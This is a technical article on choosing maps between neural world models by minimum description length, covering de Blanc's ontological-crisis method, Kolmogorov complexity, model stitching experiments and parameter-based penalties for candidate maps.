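# Choosing maps between neural world models by description length: computable approximations and how they fail

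## The ideal rule: pick the map with the shortest total description

A world model is a system, today usually a neural network, that represents the state of an environment and predicts what follows. Agents plan with world models, and their designers often state goals in terms of a particular model's states. When a better model replaces the old one, those goals refer to states that the new model does not have, so the designer needs a *bridge*, a map from one world model's states to another's. Usually many bridges fit the available evidence, so the designer also needs a rule for choosing among them.

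One candidate rule, from information theory, is to choose the map with the shortest total description, counting both the bits that describe the map and the bits that correct its errors. The ideal measure of description length is Kolmogorov complexity, which no algorithm can compute. Applying the rule therefore requires a *proxy*, a computable substitute that can rank maps differently from the ideal.

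### De Blanc's problem

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (De Blanc, 2011) illustrates the difficulty with an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at some temperature, which its model expresses through the movement of atoms. If the agent is then given a quantum model, that model may contain no atoms for the goal to refer to. De Blanc proposes a map φ from new states to old ones. If a utility function U assigns a number to every old state, the agent can value a new state x at U(φ(x)). U doesn't change, so what the agent now pursues depends entirely on φ.

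De Blanc chose φ by comparing predictions. The models are small and finite. For each action, a table gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and another table gives what the agent observes in each state. The method looks for φ together with a second map from old states to new ones. To test the maps, it translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there, and translates that result back. The answer should match the new model's prediction. The method runs the same test in the opposite direction, and makes two more comparisons between the models' predictions of what the agent will observe. It measures each disagreement by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is a measure of how poorly one probability distribution approximates another, and minimises the sum.

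In de Blanc's test case, an agent believes a corridor has four squares and wants to stand on the rightmost one, then learns that there are five. The best φ de Blanc found maps each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, the second square to the second, and the fourth to the third. It splits the middle square almost evenly between the old model's two inner squares. U(φ(x)) is then 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere, as desired.

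Even here, the search climbed from random starting points and stopped at several different local optima, and the reported map is the best of ten runs. Exact ties are also easy to construct. Suppose the old model contains two rooms that look alike, respond alike to every action, and are equally likely to be entered by the agent, and suppose the goal is to be in the first. A map that swaps the rooms gets exactly the same score as one that does not, because the score depends only on transitions and observations, not on U. In larger models, the choice of map is underdetermined for a simpler reason. The evidence covers only some of the states, and maps that agree on those can disagree on the rest.

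### Code lengths and Kolmogorov complexity

*Code length* is the number of bits that a stated encoding needs to transmit something. For any probability distribution p, there is a code that uses −log₂ p(x) bits for the outcome x, so an event of probability 1/8 takes 3 bits and a near-certain one takes almost none. Conversely, every code in which no codeword is the beginning of another defines a distribution in the same way. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, treats this correspondence as the foundation of the subject. Fractions of a bit can be ignored because rounding adds at most one bit to an entire message.

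The correspondence also lets us interpret de Blanc's divergences in bits. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average number of extra bits needed per outcome when outcomes follow one distribution but the code is optimal for another. De Blanc's method therefore counts the extra bits caused by wrong predictions but not the bits needed to describe the map, however contrived the map is.

Kolmogorov complexity assigns a description length to a single object without assuming a probability distribution. K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and halts, and K(x|y) is the length when the program receives y as input. Grünwald's example is a 10,000-bit string that repeats 0001. A one-line loop prints it, so its complexity is very low. For 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the shortest program almost certainly has to contain the string itself, because there are few short programs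 compared with the number of possible strings. At most one string in 2^k can have a description more than k bits shorter than itself, so the chance of saving more than 20 bits on random data is less than one in a million.

Changing the programming language changes K by at most a constant that does not depend on x, but for small data sets that constant can affect which hypothesis is chosen.

### The rule

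A *two-part code* is a message that first describes a hypothesis and then describes the data using that hypothesis. The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen developed from 1978 onward, selects the hypothesis H that minimises L(H) + L(D|H), where L is code length and D is the data. Grünwald explains it with curve fitting. A polynomial of high enough degree passes through every point, but its coefficients take many bits to write down. A straight line takes few bits to describe but leaves large deviations to correct. The total is usually shortest for a polynomial of intermediate degree.

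For bridges, the data are pairs of states: run both models on the same situations and record which new state goes with which old state. The rule then reads

minimise L(φ | both models) + L(data | φ, both models).

The first part is the *map term*, the bits that describe the map φ. The second is the *data term*, the bits that correct the map's errors. In the ideal version, the map term is K(φ | both models).

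Quinlan and Rivest (1989), in *Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle*, describe a problem close to this one. Two people have copies of the same table, but one copy lacks the last column. The person with the full copy wants to send the missing column in as few bits as possible. For a bridge, the column that both people have lists the new states, and the missing one lists the old states. Both people also have both world models, which is what "given both models" means. A bridge that refers to something already in a model ("the old temperature is variable 17 of the new model") therefore needs bits only for the reference.

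The code for the data is better justified than the code for the hypothesis. Grünwald shows that −log₂ p(data | hypothesis) is the only reasonable choice for the data, because with any other, the method would pick the wrong hypothesis even in trivial cases with unlimited data. No comparable argument determines the code for hypotheses. In a wide range of settings, any fixed code leads to the true hypothesis given enough data, but with realistic sample sizes, different codes favour different hypotheses. Quinlan and Rivest note that a wasteful code for the hypothesis favours hypotheses that are too small, while a wasteful code for the exceptions favours ones that are too large. By the same reasoning, an inefficient code for maps makes crude maps look better than they are.

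### Approaching an uncomputable quantity from above

No program can compute K. If one did, a second program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity is at least m. The second program would contain the first, whose length is fixed, and the number m, which takes roughly log₂ m bits to write. For large m, the second program would be far shorter than m bits, yet it would print a string whose shortest description is at least m bits, which is a contradiction. In *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, Vitányi (2020) proves the stronger result that no algorithm gives the right values even on an infinite selection of strings.

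The complexity of x can still be approximated from above. One runs every program up to the length of x plus a constant, each for t steps, and takes the length of the shortest that has printed x as the estimate. As t grows, the estimate never rises, and after some finite time it equals the true complexity, but there is no way to tell when this has happened. Vitányi shows that, for any fixed t and any margin, infinitely many strings have estimates that are too high by at least that margin.

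Ordinary compressors give a practical upper bound on K, because a compressed file together with its decompressor is a program that prints the original. A better compressor lowers this bound but never provides a lower bound on K. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas, 2026) reports that gzip reduces one gigabyte of Wikipedia to about 323 megabytes, while the leading entry in a public benchmark reaches about 97, in both cases including the program's own size. So gzip's figure is at least 226 megabytes too high, and nobody knows how much too high the 97 is. Vitányi defends using compressors anyway by assuming that natural files contain mostly the sort of regularity that a good compressor finds, and few hidden constructions like the digits of π. This assumption is sensible for text, but it is much less clear whether it holds for the weights of a trained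 bridge.

Lower bounds on complexity are nearly impossible to prove for large objects. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) cite Gregory Chaitin's theorem that every formal proof system has a constant such that the system cannot prove that any specific string's complexity exceeds it. They say this constant is often no more than a few thousand bits, and a neural bridge with a million parameters is far larger than that. Proving that one bridge has a shorter ideal description than another requires an upper bound for the shorter description and a lower bound for the longer one, but the lower bound is unavailable for objects of this size.

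A search can also move to a worse map while shortening the total description. Adriaans and Vitányi, in *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code*, studied searches that move through ever shorter two-part codes. The hypothesis with the shortest total code fits the data almost as well as possible, but before the search reaches it, a shorter code can come with a worse hypothesis. Improvement at every step is guaranteed only if each hypothesis is encoded in its shortest form, and no algorithm can ensure that.

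### How much of the rule is in print

Nobody appears to have published the rule for bridges as a whole. De Blanc's objective has no description-length term, and de Blanc called the method ad hoc. *Ontology identification*, an Alignment Forum page about designing an agent that maximises the amount of diamond in the universe, says there are no candidate formulas for carrying a utility function over to a new representation.

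The most similar rule comes from research on analogy. In *Measuring the Feasibility of Analogical Transfer using Complexity*, Murena (2022) measures whether knowledge of one domain (for example, that "play" becomes "played") helps in another by counting the bits it saves. The method minimises K(M | source model) + K(target case | M) over models M of the target domain, then compares the result with the minimum possible without the source model. The bridge rule has the same form, but it connects two existing models, whereas Murena's M is a new model of the target domain that is shorter to describe given the source model.

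Other parts of the rule appear in separate works. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) writes the two-part code for outputs Y given inputs X as the minimum, over functions f, of L(f) − log₂ p(Y | X; f). If X is the new states, Y the old states and f the bridge, this matches the rule except that it does not treat both models as given. Finzi and colleagues supply a version of that missing part by defining the description length of data given a model, with a limit on computing time. A forum post, *abstraction as a generalization of algorithmic markov*, has a related aim. It uses the shortest joint description of several world models to find the concepts they share, but this yields common parts rather than a map from states to states.

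The rule is built from general minimum-description-length theory, so it has that theory's guarantees and their limits. Under the usual conditions, and with enough pairs, the rule will find the bridge that best predicts the old model's states from the new model's. These guarantees concern data, and U does not appear in the theory.

### A worked example: 64 states and two bridges

Suppose the new model has 64 states, each with a 6-bit label, and the old model has 2 states. The evidence is n pairs, and we compare two maps between the models.

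Bridge 1 reads one bit of the label and maps 0 to the first old state and 1 to the second. Its description takes about 3.6 bits, of which 1 bit identifies the bit-reading family and log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits identify which of the six bits it reads. The bridge is wrong on 0.5% of the pairs.

Bridge 2 is a lookup table with one entry for each of the 64 states. It takes 1 bit for the family and 64 for the entries, 65 in all, and makes no errors.

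Quinlan and Rivest's code for exceptions describes the errors in two parts. The first part gives the number of errors k, which lies between 0 and n and so takes log₂(n+1) bits. The second part identifies which k of the n pairs are wrong. This takes log₂ C(n,k) bits, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With only two old states, knowing that a pair is wrong is enough to correct it.

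| Pairs | Bridge | Map term | Data term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | one bit of the label | 3.6 | 10.0 + 42.9 | 56 |
| 1,000 | lookup table | 65 | 10.0 | 75 |
| 10,000 | one bit of the label | 3.6 | 13.3 + 450.0 | 467 |
| 10,000 | lookup table | 65 | 13.3 | 78 |

At 1,000 pairs, the one-bit bridge has five errors and its total description is about 19 bits shorter than the table's. At 10,000 pairs, it has fifty errors and its total is almost 390 bits longer. Neither map's error rate changes, but the map term is counted only once, while the data term grows with every pair, here by roughly 0.045 bits each. The table's total becomes the shorter one between 1,400 and 1,600 pairs.

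Grünwald thinks the principle should behave this way, because choosing simple hypotheses for small samples is a strategy, and the selected hypothesis may grow more complex as data accumulate. The example fits this view if the 0.5% is real structure. If it were noise, the table would err at the same rate, both data terms would grow together, and the one-bit bridge would stay about 61 bits ahead however many pairs were added. For an agent, though, the flip means that the same two models, with the same goal, receive one translation of U after 1,000 pairs and a different one after 10,000.

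The 65 bits for the lookup table may also be more than it needs. Suppose that all the errors of the one-bit bridge come from one rare state, s. Then the table is the same function as "read that bit, and reverse the answer in state s". That description takes about 10.6 bits: 2 to name the family, now that there are three, 2.58 for the bit and 6 for the state. With the error count, the total is about 21 bits at 1,000 pairs and 24 at 10,000, far below every total in the table above. The lookup code therefore used over 54 bits more than necessary to describe its bridge, an excess we call *slack*. Under the shorter code, the rule still switches bridges as data arrive, but it does so at the first error, after about 200 pairs. The lookup code delayed the switch by more than a thousand pairs.

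## Fitting candidate maps with stitching layers

The shortest-description rule ranks candidate bridges but doesn't produce them. When both world models are neural networks, the usual way to make a bridge is model stitching, which Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced in 2015 to compare image classifiers. The early layers of one network, the *sender*, feed a small trainable map, the *stitching layer*, whose output goes into the late layers of another network, the *receiver*. If the combined network works, the map has turned the sender's states into states that the receiver can use. For a bridge, the sender is the new world model and the receiver is the old one, because the agent's goal refers to the old model's states.

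For an input x, let s(x) be the sender's activations at the join and r(x) the receiver's own activations there, and let R be the receiver's remaining layers. The receiver on its own computes R(r(x)). The stitched network computes R(φ(s(x))), where the stitching layer φ is the candidate map.

### The procedure

1. Freeze both networks. Only φ changes during training, so whatever the stitched network can do comes from the two original networks or from φ.
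2. Choose the layers to join. Most experiments join layers at the same depth in two networks of the same architecture.
3. Collect paired activations by running both networks on the same inputs and recording s(x) and r(x). These are the pairs of states that the two-part code has to describe.
4. Choose a family of maps, such as rotations or affine maps.
5. Train φ and nothing else, either to reproduce r(x) or to make the final output correct.
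6. Evaluate the stitched network on inputs that played no part in the training.

Step 3 is easy when both models receive the same observations and harder when their sensors differ. *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching* (2026) describes a method that needs no pairs. It searches for a rotation that makes the two clouds of activations coincide, without using any information about which points correspond. On pairs of identical models and a sample of 1,024 inputs, the stitched accuracy was similar to that of a fit that used all 1,024 correspondences. The shape of the cloud evidently held enough information in those cases. A symmetric cloud would not, for the same reason that de Blanc's score cannot distinguish two identical rooms.

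### Families of maps

Choosing a family of maps means deciding which differences between two networks don't matter. If φ can be any rotation, then two networks whose activations differ only by a rotation count as the same.

| Family | What φ can do | Differences it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | reorder the units | the numbering of units |
| Orthogonal | rotate and reflect | the choice of axes |
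| Rank at most k | pass k combinations of units | anything outside k directions |
| Affine | apply any matrix, then add a constant | stretching, skewing and offset as well as rotation |
| 1×1 convolution | apply one affine map at every image position | the same, but never a change of position |
| Two-layer network | apply two affine maps with a nonlinearity between them | some curved distortions too |

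The order is only roughly from narrow to wide. Every permutation is orthogonal and every orthogonal map is affine, but a low-rank map is never orthogonal, because orthogonal maps discard no information. A 1×1 convolution is the usual choice for networks that process images, whose activations form a grid with a list of channel values at each position. It applies the same linear map to the channels at each position, so it has far less freedom than an affine map on the whole grid. The equivalent for transformers applies the same linear map to every token.

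For several families the best fit to the pairs has a formula. Put the sender's activations in the rows of a matrix A and the receiver's in the rows of B, and look for the matrix M that minimises the squared distance between AM and B. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, list the solutions:

- For any linear map, M = A⁺B, where A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A.
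- For an orthogonal map, take the singular value decomposition AᵀB = USVᵀ. Then M = UVᵀ. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem.
- For a map of rank at most k, start from the best linear map and keep only the k directions that account for most of its output.

Permutations are too restrictive to map between trained networks. Csiszárik and colleagues also tested sparse maps, which fall between permutations and full matrices, by penalising non-zero entries during training. When 80 to 90% of the entries were zero, maps fitted to the receiver's activations lost accuracy drastically, though maps trained on the final output still worked to some degree. Individual units in one network therefore don't usually correspond to individual units in the other, even when the networks differ only in their random initialisation.

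Giving the map more freedom does not always improve accuracy. In *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment*, Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2023) joined pre-trained image encoders to linear classifiers trained on other encoders' outputs. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs labelled with a hundred classes, the classifiers averaged 0.76 accuracy with their own encoders and 0.07 with a different encoder and no map. An orthogonal map raised the latter to 0.71, an unrestricted linear map to 0.62 and an affine map to 0.68.

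Since every orthogonal map is also linear, the best linear map must fit the training pairs at least as well as the best orthogonal one. It probably scored lower because Maiorca and colleagues used only about as many pairs as the activations have dimensions. With so few pairs, a linear map can reproduce them almost exactly, including patterns that arose by chance. (They fitted the affine map by gradient descent, which may have stopped before reaching so close a fit.) The orthogonal map doesn't always score higher. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the affine map scored 0.94 and the orthogonal one 0.91, and scores on CIFAR-100 vary by about 0.1 or more depending on the encoder and classifier. A designer should therefore fit several families rather than assume that the widest contains the best map.

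### The stitching penalty

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, turned stitching into a measurement. Their *stitching penalty* is

min over φ in the family of Loss(R∘φ∘s) − Loss(R∘r),

the loss of the best stitched network minus the loss of the unstitched receiver. If the loss is classification error, a penalty of 3% means that replacing the receiver's early layers with the sender's costs three points of accuracy. The penalty can also be negative. In one of their experiments, the sender had learned from 25,000 images and the receiver from 10,000, and the stitched network did better than the receiver alone. Wide networks likewise improved narrow ones, but not the reverse. This is encouraging for bridges, where the sender is usually the better model.

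Bansal and colleagues argue that the map should be trainable but have little capacity. With no map at all, stitching fails even for two networks that are identical except for the order of their units. With too much capacity, the map or the retrained layers learn the task themselves, so success is no longer evidence about the sender. They showed this by retraining all of the receiver's late layers on top of a frozen sender. In some cases, the results were similar whether the sender was trained or had random weights.

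The same comparison serves as a control for stitching. Stitching a random, untrained sender to a trained receiver through a 1×1 convolution gave a high penalty at late layers, as it should, but a low one at early layers. A successful stitch near the input is therefore weak evidence that the sender has learned anything, because a few random layers preserve most of the image, which the receiver's remaining layers can then process. The size of the map mattered less in this setting, where widening the convolution from 1×1 to as much as 9×9 hardly changed the test error.

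The minimum in the formula is also an ideal, because gradient descent may not find the best map in the family. Csiszárik and colleagues trained stitching layers 50 times from random starting points and 50 times from the least-squares fit. Some of the random starts ended at poor maps, while the least-squares starts consistently did well. Most later work starts from the least-squares fit.

Good maps are also not unique. On the first three layers of a ten-layer network, different runs produced maps that each kept at least 80% of the receiver's accuracy. Averages of two such maps did not perform comparably, so the runs had found different solutions. The penalty gives no basis for choosing among them, but the map term in the two-part code could, if it can be computed.

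### What the map is trained to reproduce

The rule also needs a data term, and the training target settles what that term counts. Four targets are in use.

| Target | What training minimises | Data to be explained |
|---|---|---|
| Direct matching | distance between φ(s(x)) and r(x) | the receiver's activations at the join |
| Functional latent alignment | average relative distance at the join and at later layers before the output | the receiver's activations at all of those layers |
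| Soft-label matching | cross-entropy between the stitched output and the receiver's own output | the receiver's outputs |
| Task-loss matching | cross-entropy between the stitched output and the correct label | the labels |

Cross-entropy is a code length. In task-loss matching, the loss summed over the data, with logarithms to base 2, is the number of bits needed to send the correct labels to someone who has the inputs and the stitched network. In soft-label matching, it is the average number of bits needed to send labels drawn from the receiver's output distribution. This average is the entropy of that distribution plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence that de Blanc minimised.

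Direct matching needs one more assumption, because activations are real numbers. Suppose we round them to steps of size δ and encode each error e with a normal distribution of standard deviation σ. Each activation then costs about

log₂(σ√(2π)/δ) + e²/(2σ² ln 2) bits.

For fixed σ, minimising the squared distance minimises the data term. If σ is instead set to the typical size of the errors, halving the errors saves one bit per activation.

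The size of the data term depends heavily on the target. With 10,000 inputs, ten possible labels and 384-dimensional states, sending all the labels without a model takes about 33,000 bits, so no bridge can save more than that. Under direct matching, halving the errors saves 3.84 million bits. A map whose description takes far more bits than it saves on the labels may still save more than it adds when the target is the activations. Two designers who apply the same rule to the same networks can therefore choose very different bridges if they use different targets.

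Only direct matching describes the pairs of states in the form the rule requires. However, it penalizes errors equally in all directions, whether or not the receiver uses them. Csiszárik and colleagues compared the two approaches on three kinds of convolutional network. Task-loss matching, which in their case meant imitating the receiver's outputs, came close to full accuracy on one of the networks, while direct matching collapsed at several layers. Task-loss matching also did better when they limited the map to rank 4, 8 or 16. Evidently, the later layers do not always depend on the directions in which activations vary most. If an agent's goal depends on a direction with little variation, direct matching may fail to preserve it.

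Task-loss matching has a more serious problem. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, tested it with a question that has an obvious answer: within a single network, which layer is most similar to a given layer? They stitched every layer to every other and took the highest accuracy as the answer. Direct matching picked the layer itself every time. Task-loss matching did so 64% of the time in ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and 24% of the time in a small vision transformer. Between separately trained copies of ResNet-18, direct matching identified the corresponding layer in 66% of cases and task-loss matching in 35%. (On the transformer both did badly, at 12% and 10%.)

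To find out why, they trained detectors to tell the receiver's normal activations from abnormal ones. In most cases, the detectors completely separated the states produced by task-loss matching from those the receiver produces on its own. The stitched network gave the right answers through states that never occur in the receiver, even though every map was affine and training had started from the direct-matching solution.

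That may be harmless for a classifier, but it is a serious fault in a bridge, because the utility function U was specified for the states that the old model actually reaches, and nobody has checked what value it gives to others. Task-loss matching is still useful for ruling out candidates. Balogh and Jelasity note that if it finds no working map in a family, that is good evidence that the two representations are incompatible.

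Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Model Stitching by Functional Latent Alignment*, wanted the advantages of both. Their loss is

Σ C_l · ‖R_l(φ(s(x))) − r_l(x)‖ / ‖r_l(x)‖,

where l runs over the join and the later layers up to the last one before the output, r_l(x) is the receiver's normal activation at layer l, R_l computes the activation at that layer from the stitched state, and the weights C_l add up to 1. An error at the join that later layers amplify costs more, and one that they discard costs less. The output plays no part, so that the map cannot profit from quirks in how the receiver draws its final decisions.

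In one test, Athanasiadis and colleagues trained stitching layers on images from only some of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 and evaluated them on all ten. With a sender trained on other images, functional latent alignment kept the most accuracy, and the two output-based targets overfitted more than the two activation-based ones. They also found that earlier comparisons had underrated direct matching, partly because they fitted it to only 100 images. Their own method can still be affected by misleading cues in the training images, which matters more when short maps are compared on accuracy.

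The sum above double-counts information when used as a data term. The receiver and its exact activations at the join determine every later layer, so sending corrections for each layer separately repeats much of the same information. Functional latent alignment is better understood as a way to find candidate maps, which the designer can then score with a proper code for the activations at the join or for the outputs.

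Nearly all of this evidence comes from image classifiers, which have a single correct output per input, whereas world models make predictions that feed into further predictions.

### Stitched world models

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, stitched world models together. They used DINO-WM, in which a frozen image encoder turns each video frame into features and a six-layer transformer, the predictor, forecasts the next frame's features from recent frames and actions. They trained separate predictors on three encoders: DINOv2 (trained on images alone), SigLIP (trained to match images to text) and MAE (trained to fill in hidden parts of images). Then they put the first k layers of one predictor in front of the remaining layers of another.

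Two small networks, each with two layers, connect the parts of the stitched model. One sits where the parts join. The other converts the last layer's output back into image features, because the planner feeds each prediction back in as the next input. All other weights stay frozen. The score is the share of tasks an agent completes when it plans with the stitched model. The planner simulates many action sequences with the model and picks the one whose predicted final state is closest to the goal.

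The tasks come from two navigation environments, PointMaze and Wall. In PointMaze, the unstitched success rates are 1.00 for the smallest DINOv2 encoder, 1.00 for SigLIP and 0.88 for MAE. In Wall, they are 0.90, 0.86 and 0.56, respectively. The following results are for stitched models with three layers from each predictor.

| Layers 1–3 | Layers 4–6 | PointMaze | Wall | Retention score, Wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
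| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| SigLIP | MAE | 0.88 | 0.50 | 1.04 |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 0.74 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| MAE | SigLIP | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All the rates are multiples of 0.02, consistent with 50 attempts per model. If each model did have 50 attempts, the difference between 0.62 and 0.64 is one attempt, and gaps of less than about 0.15 could easily be chance.

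Li and colleagues try to make pairs comparable with a *retention score*, which divides the stitched success rate by the product of the two unstitched rates. The last column shows the result for the figures above. The product is an odd choice, because it is smaller than either rate. Two models that each succeed half the time would get a perfect score of 1 if their stitched version succeeded a quarter of the time. In Wall, SigLIP followed by MAE scores 1.04, though it completes fewer tasks (0.50) than either model does alone (0.86 and 0.56). The paper's discussion gives MAE's rate in Wall as 0.66 instead of 0.56, which would lower this score to 0.88. Dividing by the receiver's own rate would measure the stitching penalty more closely and be easier to interpret.

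With DINOv2 in front of SigLIP, joining them deeper raised success in Wall from 0.30 with one DINOv2 layer to 0.38 with two and 0.62 with three. In PointMaze, success barely changed (0.86, 0.86 and 0.90). Li and colleagues varied the depth only for this pair, then used three layers for every other pair, so some of those pairs might do better at a different depth.

Direction mattered even more. DINOv2's early layers stitched to MAE's late layers complete 42% of the Wall tasks, and the reverse completes 2%. Li and colleagues attribute this to MAE being a weaker planner in Wall, so that its early layers lack information that no small map could restore. This can't be the whole explanation, because MAE's own late layers receive only what its early layers pass on, and with them it completes 56% of the tasks. Much of the necessary information must therefore be in the early layers, in a form that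 the connecting network failed to translate. For a bridge, this means that a stitch may fail because of the family of maps or the training, even when the new model contains all the information the old one needs.

It is harder to say how much of the success is due to the connecting networks. There are two of them, both nonlinear, and the experiment does not penalize their complexity. Li and colleagues do not report stitching an untrained predictor, the control that Bansal and colleagues used. The omission matters most in PointMaze, where one layer of DINOv2 in front of five layers of SigLIP scores 0.86 and no combination falls below 0.72. An untrained layer might do as well there. In Wall, the two failures with MAE in front are a partial control, because they show that connecting networks of this kind cannot make every sender work.

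These results also lack a data term, because they report success rates rather than code lengths for states. Li and colleagues do not state which loss they used to train the connecting networks. Comparing these networks by total description length would require choosing what they must reproduce (the old predictor's activations, its forecasts or the success of its plans) and encoding that.

### Reusing a controller through a fitted map

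In *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*, Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) split trained agents into an encoder, which turns screen images into an internal state, and a controller, which turns that state into actions. They then connected one agent's encoder to another agent's controller through an affine map. This comes closer to what a bridge is for, because the controller stays fixed and acts on translated states, just as U stays fixed in U(φ(x)).

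The agents had learned under different conditions, such as different background colours, so their inputs did not come in pairs. Where Ricciardi and colleagues knew the visual change exactly, they made pairs by applying it to the images. Otherwise they replayed the same actions in both versions of the environment from the same random seed, which works only if the environment is deterministic. They fitted the map to these pairs by direct matching, with no further training.

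The method worked well in CarRacing, a driving game. When the encoder and controller came from different agents, both trained on a green background, the average score was 822 with the map and 175 without it. Across the nine combinations of green, red and blue backgrounds, scores ranged from 786 to 859 with the map and from −4 to 175 without it. Encoders trained on a more distant view of the track scored somewhat lower, from 712 to 727. The map also let controllers trained for a slower driving task work with encoders from other agents, though less reliably. One such combination averaged 764 with a standard deviation of 287.

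Stitching worked much worse in LunarLander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft. With a white background on both sides, the stitched agents averaged 19 points, compared with −413 without a map and 221 for agents trained as a whole. When the controller came from a version with weaker gravity, the scores were below −200. Ricciardi and colleagues suspect that landing is so sensitive that a slight misalignment can cause a crash.

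The maps themselves looked excellent, with an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.99 between translated states and the receiver's own states in both games (1 means that they point in exactly the same direction). *Do-JEPA* (2026) reports a similar gap for world models: an adapted model had a one-step cosine similarity of 0.999 with the original and still lost 16 percentage points of planning success. Small errors accumulate when each state leads to the next, so that work measures error over five predicted steps instead of one. A data term built from single pairs of states would add almost nothing to the description length for the errors that make such a bridge fail. A data term built from whole sequences, in which the model keeps predicting from each translated state, would add more as those errors grow.

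## Charging for a map by its parameters

Stitching produces candidate maps and shows what errors they leave. The two-part code also needs a term for the map itself, and the simplest one counts the free parameters in the map's family and assigns a fixed number of bits to each. Bansal and colleagues keep stitching layers simple by restricting them to a narrow family. With a bit count, the designer can also work out how much accuracy a wider family must add to be worth using.

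### How many bits a parameter needs

A weight is a real number, so the designer has to round it to a grid before sending it. A finer grid lengthens the map term but shortens the data term. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) notes that the choice of grid affects this trade-off, and *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) treats the precision of each parameter as another quantity to optimise.

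For a single parameter, suppose that its value lies in a range of width R and that grid points are Δ apart. Naming a grid point takes log₂(R/Δ) bits. Rounding moves the parameter from its best-fitting value by an average squared distance of Δ²/12, and near the best fit the data term rises in proportion to that squared distance and to n, the number of observations. The total cost is

log₂(R/Δ) + nIΔ²/(24 ln 2) bits,

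where I is the Fisher information, a measure of how steeply one observation's code length rises as the parameter moves away from its best value. The cost is lowest at Δ = √(12/(nI)), where it equals

½ log₂ n + log₂(R√I) − 1.07 bits.

Only the first term grows with the amount of data. The standard penalty keeps only that term, so k parameters add (k/2) log₂ n bits to the description length. For n = 100,000 this is 8.3 bits per parameter, and quadrupling the data adds one more bit per parameter.

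The best grid spacing for a parameter is about 3.5 standard errors of its estimate, and both shrink as 1/√n. There is no sense in encoding a parameter more precisely than the data can determine it, as *The Minimum Description Length Principle and Model Selection in Spectropolarimetry* notes. A grid with spacing 1/n, which Grünwald tries first for a simple model of sequences, needs twice as many bits.

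According to *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019), the derivation holds for many standard models, including linear regression, as long as the best-fitting parameters are not near the edge of their range. The number of parameters must also be much smaller than n. With direct matching, an affine map between 384-dimensional states meets this condition despite having 147,840 parameters, because each output coordinate depends on its own 385 parameters. The fit therefore splits into 384 separate regressions with 100,000 observations each. Task-loss matching doesn't split this way because all the parameters are fitted together to one label per input, so the standard parameter penalty has no justification there.

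Stitching layers with a nonlinearity cause a different problem. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) point out that the derivation assumes that different parameters always give different predictions, which is false for neural networks. They prove that there is a two-part code whose excess length grows as λ log n, where λ describes how quickly the set of nearly optimal parameters shrinks as the tolerance for error tightens. λ is k/2 in a regular model and smaller otherwise. Their three illustrations all have two parameters, but λ is 1, ½ and ¼. At n = 100,000, the leading terms are therefore 16.6, 8.3 and 4.2 bits, whereas counting parameters gives 16.6 bits for all three. Nobody knows the true λ of a large transformer, and estimates are sensitive to the estimator's settings.

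### Prices at width 384

Suppose that both models have 384 activations at the join and that the designer has 100,000 pairs of states.

| Family | Free parameters | Map term | Bits per observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | none | 2,750 bits | 0.03 |
| Affine, rank 8 | 6,464 | 54 kilobits | 0.54 |
| Orthogonal | 73,536 | 611 kilobits | 6.1 |
| Affine | 147,840 | 1.23 megabits | 12.3 |
| Affine, 32 bits per parameter | 147,840 | 4.73 megabits | 47.3 |

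A permutation has no real-valued parameters, so describing it takes only the log₂(384!) bits needed to specify one of 384! orderings. A 384×384 matrix of rank 8 has 8 × (2×384 − 8) = 6,080 degrees of freedom, and the offset adds 384. An orthogonal map has one angle for each pair of axes, for a total of 384×383/2. The full affine map has 384² matrix entries and 384 offsets.

The last column divides the bits needed to describe each map's parameters by the number of observations. The affine map needs 617 kilobits more than the orthogonal one, so it has to shorten the code for errors by 6.2 bits per observation, or only 0.016 bits per activation. If that code adapts to the typical size of the errors, reducing that size by 1.1% is enough.

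The comparison changes when the target is a label, because with ten possible labels no map can save more than 3.3 bits per observation. This limit rules out the orthogonal map and every affine map above rank 55. The orthogonal map would need about 195,000 labelled inputs before it could save as many bits as its parameters take to encode.

### Storage, quantisation, rank and sparsity

Counting 32 bits per parameter is easy because computers often store weights at that size. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, show that for whole networks this takes far more bits than sending the labels with no model. The standard formula would give 32 bits per parameter for 2⁶⁴ observations (about 18 billion billion). With 32 bits per parameter, the affine map has to reduce the typical error by 4.2% to replace the orthogonal one, so a designer who counts storage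 bits will reject some worthwhile improvements.

Quantisation measures how much precision a trained map needs. Urdshals and colleagues rounded the weights of Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters to evenly spaced levels, and found the smallest number of levels that kept the loss within 0.5 of its original value. Over a wide range of training checkpoints, this number rose linearly with the estimated λ (R² = 0.98), so two quite different measures of complexity largely agree.

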